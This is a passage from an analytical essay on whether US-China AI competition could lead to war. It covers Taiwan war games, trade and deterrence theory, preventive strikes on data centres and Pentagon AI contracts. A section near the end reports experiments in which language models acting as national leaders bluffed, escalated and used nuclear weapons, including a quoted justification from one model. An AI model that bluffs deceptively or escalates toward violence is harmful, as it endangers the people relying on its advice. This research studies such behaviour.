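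China's own chipmakers would reduce the damage, but Bloomberg Economics still expects Chinese factories to be short of 30% of the chips they need. Some people call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because they think nobody will attack a place they depend on so heavily. If they are right, that protection weakens as China comes to rely less on Taiwanese chips.

### Lost ships, aircraft and lives

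In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a war game they designed for CSIS in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Teams chose each side's moves, and fixed rules based on weapons data and past landings such as Normandy and Okinawa decided the results. The researchers ran the game 24 times. Three runs used the assumptions they thought most likely, and most of the others used assumptions that favoured China.

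In most runs, the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion or fought it to a stalemate. Both sides suffered heavily, as these average losses show:

| Assumptions | US aircraft | Japanese aircraft | Chinese aircraft | US ships | Japanese ships | Chinese ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 270 | 112 | 155 | 17 | 26 | 138 |
| Favourable to China | 484 | 161 | 327 | 14 | 14 | 113 |
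| Favourable to the US side | 200 | 90 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 129 |

Under the most likely assumptions, the United States lost two aircraft carriers in every run. About 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops died, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost*. More than 30,000 Chinese soldiers were left on Taiwan, most of whom would probably have become prisoners.

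The fighting lasted much longer in the one run where Taiwan fought alone. China took Taipei after ten weeks, with about 70,000 Chinese and 85,000 Taiwanese soldiers killed or wounded in the ground fighting.

Most of these runs covered only the first three or four weeks of a war that could last for months. The game left out civilian deaths and damage to the world economy, and it gave cyberattacks a modest role. For example, the United States could shut off power to some Chinese ports, which cut their capacity by 20% for about half a week. The researchers chose these rules before AI models like Mythos became so good at finding security flaws, so this part of the game is probably out of date.

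### Nuclear escalation

RAND thought nuclear war very unlikely, because a Chinese government losing a conventional war would be better off accepting defeat than facing the American retaliation that would follow a nuclear attack. RAND added that a nuclear war could cost at least ten times as much as the worst conventional war it had considered.

Later war games are less reassuring. The CSIS team and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added nuclear weapons to the invasion game, set it in 2028 and ran it 15 times. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Matthew Cancian, 2025) reports that seven of the teams playing China used nuclear weapons. Three runs ended in what *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham) calls a "nuclear holocaust".

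The temptation to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing, typically in the third to fifth week. China's forces on the island were running out of supplies, and defeat seemed likely to threaten Communist Party rule. Some teams then used nuclear weapons to try to rescue the campaign. A failing invasion, the good result in the conventional game, is therefore also when nuclear war becomes most likely.

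These runs do not show how likely nuclear war is. The players acted as military commanders, and the designers kept politics to a minimum. Real leaders might be more afraid than the players were of using nuclear weapons, or of how the world would judge them for it.

Other exercises suggest nuclear use could stay limited. In one exercise by the think tank CNAS (2023), the team playing China used a small nuclear weapon against the American island of Guam after attacks on the Chinese mainland. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the coalition defending Taiwan, but thought the two countries could avoid an all-out exchange. Even if it is right, relying on both governments to show restraint after a nuclear explosion would be very risky.

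### Does trade make war too expensive?

Bloomberg Economics argued in 2024 that the enormous cost of a war gives every government involved a reason to avoid one, including those that most dislike the current situation. RAND likewise called economic vulnerability a major reason neither the United States nor China is likely to start a war on purpose.

This argument is more than a century old. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and commerce, which an invader would destroy by trying to seize them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, for example, German banks would suffer too, because they depended on London. Taiwan's chip factories fit his argument well. They rely on foreign machines, materials and expertise, so an army that captured them intact might still be unable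 to run them.

Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, tested a modern version in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He found that countries with open financial markets and developed economies fought each other less, even after he accounted for whether they were democracies. But he did not think high costs were enough to prevent war. If both sides dread a war, each can press harder, hoping the other will give way. He thought open markets help by letting governments show how serious they are. If a government's threat drives investors away and the government sticks to it anyway, its rival learns that it is not bluffing, and the two can settle before fighting starts.

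The First World War is the usual objection to the idea that the cost of war keeps the peace. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and a year later the two countries were at war. Angell had argued that war would ruin the winners as well as the losers, not that it was impossible. He was largely right about the ruin, but the leaders of 1914 went to war anyway.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in 2012 that the First World War began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties with each other than the western powers had. Alliances and other commitments then drew in the countries that traded most. This is a fair defence of the theory that trade discourages war, but it gives little reassurance about Taiwan, because the United States might likewise enter a war over Taiwan to protect a partner, however much it trades with China.

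Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, argued that trade's effect on peace depends on whether a country expects that trade to continue. A country that depends heavily on trade has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to last, but it has a reason to fight while it still can if it expects its partners to cut it off.

A made-up example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a country, while losing it would cost 15 because the country would have to replace things it has long imported. If it thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, peace is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −7.5. A country that expects a war to cost it 5 would prefer peace in the first case and war in the second, switching at a 40% chance. But if it expects a war to cost more than 15, it would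 prefer peace even if it were certain to lose the trade.

The classic example is Japan, which imported most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders chose to attack before their reserves ran out, although many of them doubted they could win a long war.

Copeland's theory helps explain why advocates of healthy competition emphasise rules so strongly. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, argues that the trade agreements made after 1945 helped preserve peace by limiting economic rivalry, and that disregard for them now makes war more likely. On Copeland's account, such rules matter because they let a country count on its trade.

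The theory also shows how the economic deterrent could disappear. When Góes and Bekkers modelled a full split in world trade, the typical economy in China's bloc ended up 10.5% poorer in 2040. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cost China 11% in its first year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the economic pain of a war would come from losing trade. If Beijing decided that it would lose that trade anyway, the prospect of losing it in a war would do much less to hold it back. (Whether American chip controls have already pushed Beijing in this direction is a separate question.)

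### The case for peace through strength

People who want more military force agree with their critics about how terrible a war would be. Cancian and his colleagues describe very heavy losses on both sides and conclude that the United States must "strengthen deterrence immediately". They see those losses as a reason to make sure that nobody thinks they could win a war.

There is a strong argument that trade would do little to prevent an attack on Taiwan if Beijing values the island highly enough. An attack makes sense to a government if the value it puts on winning, multiplied by its chance of winning, is greater than the cost. Suppose Beijing values Taiwan at 100 and expects a war to cost 30. It would attack if it thought its chance of winning was above 30%. If trade raised the cost to 50, that threshold would rise to 50%, so trade would help a lot. But if Beijing valued Taiwan at 1,000,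 the same increase in cost would raise the threshold only from 3% to 5%. The only reliable way to prevent an attack would then be to leave China with practically no chance of winning.

Beijing may well value Taiwan enough to accept the damage from a war. Xi has tied his own legitimacy to unification, and USIP's *Costly Conflict* says it is unclear how much he would sacrifice for it. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, in their chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), think a Chinese government already set on a major war would treat the economic damage as secondary. Bloomberg Economics, which focuses on GDP, also says Beijing probably holds back because an invasion might fail if the United States intervened.

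A government that expects a quick victory may also expect to avoid most of the costs. Dobell (2026) writes in *What a Taiwan war would mean* that China plans for a quick win over Taiwan. Cancian compares this danger with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin expected to be over quickly. RAND reviewed past wars between great powers and found that predictions about who would fight, and for how long, were often wrong. Strong defences make it harder for a government to expect a quick victory.

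In smaller crises, trade would deter China only if Taiwan and its partners had the military strength to resist until the economic costs built up. Wright and Vest point out that exports make up 20% of China's GDP and that weak demand at home has made the country more reliant on foreign customers. A short quarantine of Taiwan's ports would still cost China little, because companies could draw on their stocks of chips and foreign governments would have little time to organise sanctions. If Taiwan and its partners could hold out, however, investors would start to leave and Beijing would have a growing reason to stop.

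Military strength can also backfire. In the CSIS games, American carriers sent close to Taiwan to deter an attack became easy targets. RAND warned that when both sides can destroy each other's forces quickly, each has a reason to strike first. The fear of war can weaken the defender too. If Beijing thinks Americans would not accept thousands of deaths for Taiwan, it may doubt that they would fight at all.

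Military strength also does little to deter Beijing if it thinks that doing nothing would be worse than losing. Bonnie Glaser, the editor of *If China Attacks Taiwan*, expects Xi to attack even at a very high cost if he believes that Taiwan is about to separate permanently with American support. To prevent such an attack, Washington would have to persuade him that it does not support independence, which more missiles would not do. Some deterrence specialists therefore want diplomacy as well. Dobbins, Scobell and colleagues recommend stronger channels for crisis communication in *Conflict with China Revisited*, including regular contact between the two militaries.

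Someone can fully accept the case for defending Taiwan with force without supporting militarised competition over AI. Cancian and his colleagues recommend anti-ship missiles, submarines, stronger shelters for aircraft and better-trained Taiwanese soldiers. None of this requires the United States to treat AI mainly as a weapon or to threaten Chinese laboratories. People who want to militarise AI also need to argue that AI will decide who wins a war over Taiwan, or that a rival's lead in AI would be dangerous in itself.

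### What evidence could settle it

For decades, the United States and China traded heavily while the United States had a much stronger military. Both theories predicted peace under those conditions, so the long peace between the two countries does not show which one is right.

The theories make different predictions when trade and military power move in different directions. In 1996 the United States could warn China off by sending an aircraft carrier group towards Taiwan. According to Bloomberg Economics, the United States no longer has a decisive military advantage, yet China has not invaded. This counts a little against the view that only American superiority keeps the peace. But China could still lose a war over Taiwan, and a serious risk of defeat may be enough to deter it.

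Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts against relying on trade to keep the peace. Europe was the main buyer of Russian gas in 2022, and the prospect of losing those sales did not stop Putin. But he may have expected Europe to keep buying, and he underestimated Ukraine's army. A stronger Ukraine might have deterred him, but so might a credible European threat to stop buying Russian gas.

A limited crisis over Taiwan would give better evidence of whether economic losses or military force deters Beijing. The economic argument would gain support if Beijing backed down as investors fled and export orders dried up, before the military balance had changed, and the military argument would gain support if it ignored those losses and stopped only when American warships got through. Researchers could also watch whether China stockpiles food and fuel and moves its savings out of reach of sanctions. Such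 preparations would show that it was at least taking the economic costs seriously, although it might be preparing to survive a war it means to start.

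## How could competition over AI lead to war?

War does so much damage to both sides that it is hard to explain why governments ever choose it. James Fearon, an American political scientist, set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose the United States and China are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both would be better off with any deal that gives China between 40 and 60 and the United States the rest. The width of that range, 20, is the sum of what the two countries would lose from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

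Fearon found two main reasons why governments that weigh the harm of war might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its own strength and reason to hide or exaggerate it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, which is how Beijing sees sovereignty over Taiwan, but he thought countries could usually settle these by offering something else in return.

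Competition over AI could make both problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the leading current account of how. In an AI race, countries compete to reach some level of AI first because they believe that being first matters greatly. The three philosophers and political scientists see three dangers for a country that starts one: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of AI built in haste. They argue that a race could lead to war by leaving leaders less time to decide, making it unclear who is stronger, and raising fears that one side is about to pull ahead.

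### Precautions that look like threats

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Robert Jervis, who gave the standard account in 1978, thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Defensive AI is very hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software. Beijing cannot see which use Washington has in mind, so it has reason to prepare for the worse one. Private companies can also add to the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, points out in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that they do much of the leading work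 on their own timetables, so a company's decision could raise tensions that neither government wanted.

Experts disagree about whether AI will make attacking easier. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it will, for example by helping people invent new biological weapons. Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, guesses that it will favour defence on the battlefield, because troops must cross open ground to take territory and better surveillance makes them easier to hit there. If he is right, both countries could add AI to their armies without becoming much more afraid of invasion.

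The security dilemma explains why countries arm, but an arms race does not always lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly. An arms race leads to war only if it creates or worsens one of Fearon's two problems.

### A rival that will soon be stronger

A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out when this problem leads to war.

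In the earlier example of a dispute over something worth 100, new AI might be about to raise the American chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. The United States could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it would accept no less than 70 in a deal, leaving China with at most 30. China can expect 50 − 10 = 40 if it fights now, so it would do better to attack before the AI is ready. Both countries would prefer a permanent even split to war now, and the United States might sincerely promise to keep to one, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

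Powell's condition is that the shift in power must be larger than what the two countries save by staying at peace. Here the shift is worth 30 and peace saves 20, so China attacks. The costlier the war, the larger the shift it takes to provoke one:

| Cost of war to each country | What peace saves | China attacks if the American chance of winning will rise above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 70% |
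| 20 | 40 | 90% |
| 25 or more | 50 or more | No shift is large enough |

The shift in power must also be fast to cause a war. If American strength grew over twenty years, the United States could give China favourable terms in each year's deals, and in any year China would lose less by waiting than by fighting. A sudden breakthrough leaves no time for these concessions.

The enormous losses that economists and war games predict for a war over Taiwan should therefore also help to prevent this kind of war. But the figures in the table hold only if a war would cost the United States as much after the breakthrough as before it. Some people expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Suppose a war would cost each country 20 today, but the new AI would let the United States fight later at no cost to itself. China would then attack if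 it expected the American chance of winning to rise above 70%, rather than above 90%. A country can therefore have reason to start even a very costly war if it expects a later one to cost its rival almost nothing.

Even healthy competition over AI could shift the balance of power dangerously, because a country that grew rich from civilian AI could spend the money on weapons. That shift would probably be slower than one caused by militarised competition, since it takes years to turn wealth into armed forces, and the other country could adopt much of the same technology in the meantime. Seeking AI mainly for advantage in war also gives the rival more reason to think that the stronger country will use its strength.

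People who want the United States to arm can use the same calculation. If China puts AI into its forces whatever Washington does, American restraint makes the shift in power larger and gives the United States, rather than China, a reason to strike early. Powell's condition favours keeping the two countries in step, whether both hold back or both arm at the same pace.

### Disagreement about who would win

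War can also start when both countries are too confident. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from fighting. Together they want at least 110, so no deal is possible. The same is true whenever their estimates add up to more than 120%. If the damage to each were 20, the estimates would have to add up to more than 140%, so it would take more overconfidence to rule out a deal.

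Rendall and colleagues think such mistakes are likely with AI. A government can count its rival's planes and missiles, but AI systems are hard to count, and tests of their abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

A country cannot easily correct a rival's underestimate of its cyberattack abilities by demonstrating them. If the United States proved that it could switch off a Chinese air defence network, Chinese engineers would find the flaw and fix it. Each country therefore keeps its best methods secret, which may lead the other to underestimate it. Nuclear weapons are different because a country can test one in public without making it less effective.

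Doubt can also make governments more careful. Fearon notes that a commander who suspects that an enemy has broken into the army's systems cannot be confident that any complicated operation will work. He thinks this doubt could be a mild force for peace if both sides share it. The dangerous case is a country that feels sure both that its own systems are secure and that it has broken into its rival's.

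### Less time to decide

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to judge the warning and correctly decided that it was a false alarm. If AI speeds up warfare, officers in his position will have less time to question such warnings.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would bring military AI into use sooner, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and perhaps lead some governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A weaker country might find this attractive if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent, since it was designed to ensure a counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues also worry that AI trained on human data will repeat human biases, and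 that an enemy could trick it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* calls it unlikely that any government will let machines launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese governments have both said that humans should keep control of that decision. But the paper argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves, through arms racing and miscalculation among other things.

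Even if humans are promised control over nuclear weapons, AI could still affect the information they see. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command systems. Some experts quoted in the article fear that a flawed AI system's output will lead officials to believe that a nuclear conflict is unavoidable.

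Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the 2025 collection, raises a good historical objection to all this. He thinks there is strong evidence that wars start because somebody decides to fight, not by accident. A false alarm or a runaway drone is therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect a war and have to decide quickly whether it has begun.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

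Nuclear weapons deter attack because neither country can destroy the other's arsenal quickly enough to escape retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI could change this. It might find submarines and mobile missile launchers by combining data from huge numbers of sensors, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Either capability would make war much less dangerous for the country that had it.

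Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat both. A country that wants to disarm its rival has to destroy practically every weapon on the first try, with no chance to rehearse. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attack succeeded or failed independently, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or hiding submarines in a large lake that enemy navies cannot reach.

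The 37% figure depends on the launchers being separate targets. A cyberattack on their shared command network might disable all of them at once. Fearon proposes isolating such networks much more strictly from the outside world. He adds that the cyberattack's effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

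Fearon is even more sceptical of perfect missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that lost faith in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, including by smuggling small ones into its rival's territory. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which continues despite enormous efforts to stop it. He thinks AI would need something close to mind control to prevent all such smuggling.

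Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that AI will let one country safely disarm another, but the countermeasures he mentions are less reassuring. One is to program missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, which he calls dangerous. If a country hid nuclear weapons on foreign soil, their discovery could start a crisis. Fearon accepts that a race to restore deterrence would bring new risks, and he worries more about a tense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first than about a planned attack. Rendall and colleagues agree that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

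Nuclear deterrence also protects a country's homeland better than it protects distant territory. Fearon compares war between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and war with them to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country will accept a very high risk to prevent its own conquest, but perhaps not to defend a distant island. He gives the example of China using better AI targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI could therefore change each side's chances in a war over Taiwan, the war the two countries are most likely to fight, even if nuclear deterrence remains intact.

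### Would a government attack to stop its rival's AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It finds that an attack is relatively more likely if a country already has AGI and wants to remain the only one with it than if it wants to stop a rival from developing AGI first.

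Leaders deciding whether to attack a rival consider four things, according to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. These are how the balance of power will shift, how well an attack would prevent that shift, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they expect a conflict with the rival anyway. Powell's condition covers the shift and the losses. The other two matter just as much in practice, because bombing a data centre is pointless if the rival has copied its models elsewhere, and a government that expects to live peacefully beside a stronger neighbour has little reason to attack it.

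The danger of war is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. Clark sees a dilemma here for government advisers. If powerful AI is coming, not telling leaders about it seems reckless, but leaders who fully believe in it are the most likely to attack. So when American officials say that everything depends on winning at AI, they give Beijing a reason to fear an American victory.

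Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this is especially likely if the government could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They acknowledge several reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop an AI programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

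The first of these reasons no longer looks very strong, since officials such as Bessent already treat AI as a matter of national survival. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, lists military strikes on Chinese data centres as an option to consider, though he wants planners to weigh the risk of a general war. Studying such strikes is far from choosing them, but Chinese officials can also read the report.

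Stealing a rival's AI is easier than going to war over it. CNAS also suggests that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. Mueller thinks China may be content to let the Americans build it first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A government planning to copy a rival's work would not want to destroy the laboratories producing it. Easy copying also shortens any lead, which gives a rival less reason to attack. Tight secrecy around American AI may therefore raise the risk of war.

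CNAS itself doubts that AGI would bring power automatically. A country with AGI would still need to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost. If that took years, the shift in power would be slow, and Powell's condition would be harder to meet.

Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, partly because of the island's chip factories. War seems more likely to start this way than with an attack on a data centre in Shenzhen or Texas, because the two countries already have forces in the area and plans to use them.

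They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, since China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and should prioritise making AI safe, both on its own and with China. In particular, they want the United States to share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to start a war. Sharing such methods would not weaken either country militarily, but it would also leave the balance of power unchanged, so a country that feared falling behind would still have the same motive to attack.

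### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Since each country would know the other could do this, neither would try to race ahead. The three authors thought the great powers were already roughly in this situation. They wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. They also wanted to keep dangerous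 AI from terrorists and strengthen American industry.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that two countries will not attack each other if both would be destroyed. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and counts MAIM among those that adapt nuclear strategy. She defends such comparisons as a way to think clearly about where the two technologies differ. One important difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could miss, while under MAIM a country has to act before its rival finishes a project, based on intelligence about the project's progress and purpose.

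MAIM is militarised competition by the definition used here, because it threatens force over AI itself. Its supporters would answer that the threat exists to prevent a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) have some sympathy for this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They think deterrence would slow both countries down and is especially worth considering if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive strategic advantage is close.

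But they also warn that it could lead to military escalation, and could delay AI progress but not stop it for good. Their most serious objection is that if better defences made AI projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

This means MAIM conflicts with another proposal for keeping the peace. The RAND researchers recommend spreading data centres out, strengthening them and building spares, so that an attack would take more resources and achieve less. Under MAIM, projects should stay vulnerable, so a country cannot easily do both. Where the two conflict, resilience seems the better choice, because a country can protect its own data centres without judging what its rival intends, and a mistake in doing so does not start a war, although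 resilience does nothing to slow the race.

Others base whole strategies on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the 2025 collection, would keep the threat of force, but only for extreme cases in which a country had broken safety rules that a coalition had clearly set out beforehand. Governments would then at least know which actions would lead to an attack.

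### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied how language models behave when put in charge of countries. Copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

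All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms even after a calm start. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack.

Those models are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

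The models reasoned well about each other and often bluffed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although attacks on the scale of all-out nuclear war were rare. Threats more often provoked escalation than made the other side back down. No model surrendered or gave way on the dispute, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

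For comparison with the 95% figure, human teams playing China used nuclear weapons in seven of 15 runs of the nuclear version of the CSIS war game. The two games are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that people in war games are not very restrained either. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by giving the same fictional US-China crisis to language models and to more than a hundred national security experts. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but chose some different actions and could be more aggressive.

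These experiments matter mainly for how AI might advise leaders, since nobody has proposed putting a chatbot in charge of nuclear weapons. According to Futurism, some American commanders already want a system that could draw on the results of war games to help them in a crisis. Payne's results suggest that if both sides' systems predict that threats will work and never recommend giving way, leaders who follow their advice will keep escalating. Developers could probably train a more cautious system, but a government might not want one if it thought its rival's was bolder.

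### Could AI make war less likely?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous years are those before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks it could be safer to develop AGI quickly, provided countries can see roughly how much progress the others have made.

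She expects AGI, once it exists, to help prevent miscalculation. A government considering a blockade could ask the system how the move would affect its own economy, how the other side would interpret it and how likely it was to lead to fighting. Rival governments with different aims might still reach similar forecasts if their systems used similar methods and assumptions. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could bring benefits of this kind. It could help countries verify compliance with arms agreements, and it may be less prone than people to misjudgement under emotional strain. It might also help countries make binding promises, which would remove the commitment problem, but nobody has yet shown how two rivals would do this.

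Much of Kreps's argument depends on her assumption that governments and companies will publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they use. But she admits that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. If the two countries race in secret, moving quickly will not give them the shared picture she wants. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so the dangerous period could be long. Brundage, whose chapter follows hers, forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. He believes that such speed is itself the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

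Better forecasts would help with only one of Fearon's two problems. If the United States and China each think they have a 65% chance of winning, they could learn from an accurate forecast that the true figure is 50%, and then agree on a deal. But if China learned from an accurate forecast that the American chance of winning was about to rise from 50% to 80%, it would have a stronger reason to attack.

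## Can commercial AI be kept apart from military AI?

Healthy competition seems to require keeping civilian AI separate from military AI. If every improvement in chatbots also improved weapons, the two countries could not compete over chatbots without arming against each other.

Commercial AI is hard to separate from military AI because the technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. Many technologies are dual-use, but people can switch a language model from civilian to military work just by changing the request, without the new machines a car factory would need to build tanks. The same model can write a company's billing software, sort intercepted messages and look for weaknesses in a foreign network, because each job consists of reading text or code and working out what to do with it.

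Anthropic's model Claude has both commercial and military uses. Businesses use it to write software, and American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

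### The Pentagon's plans

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy, issued under the administration's new name for it, the Department of War (2026), starts seven projects. One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. A third is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The most ordinary is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.

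Hegseth also gave two orders that tie the armed forces closely to the commercial laboratories. The first is to have the newest models running within 30 days of their public release. The second tells officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that a company can't forbid military uses that the law allows.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the commercial AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates".

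By July 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In May, the Pentagon had also cleared eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). One of them was Nvidia, which also wants to sell chips to China.

### Anthropic's two limits

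Anthropic was not among the eight. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had told it to remove every limit on how the military could use Claude. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

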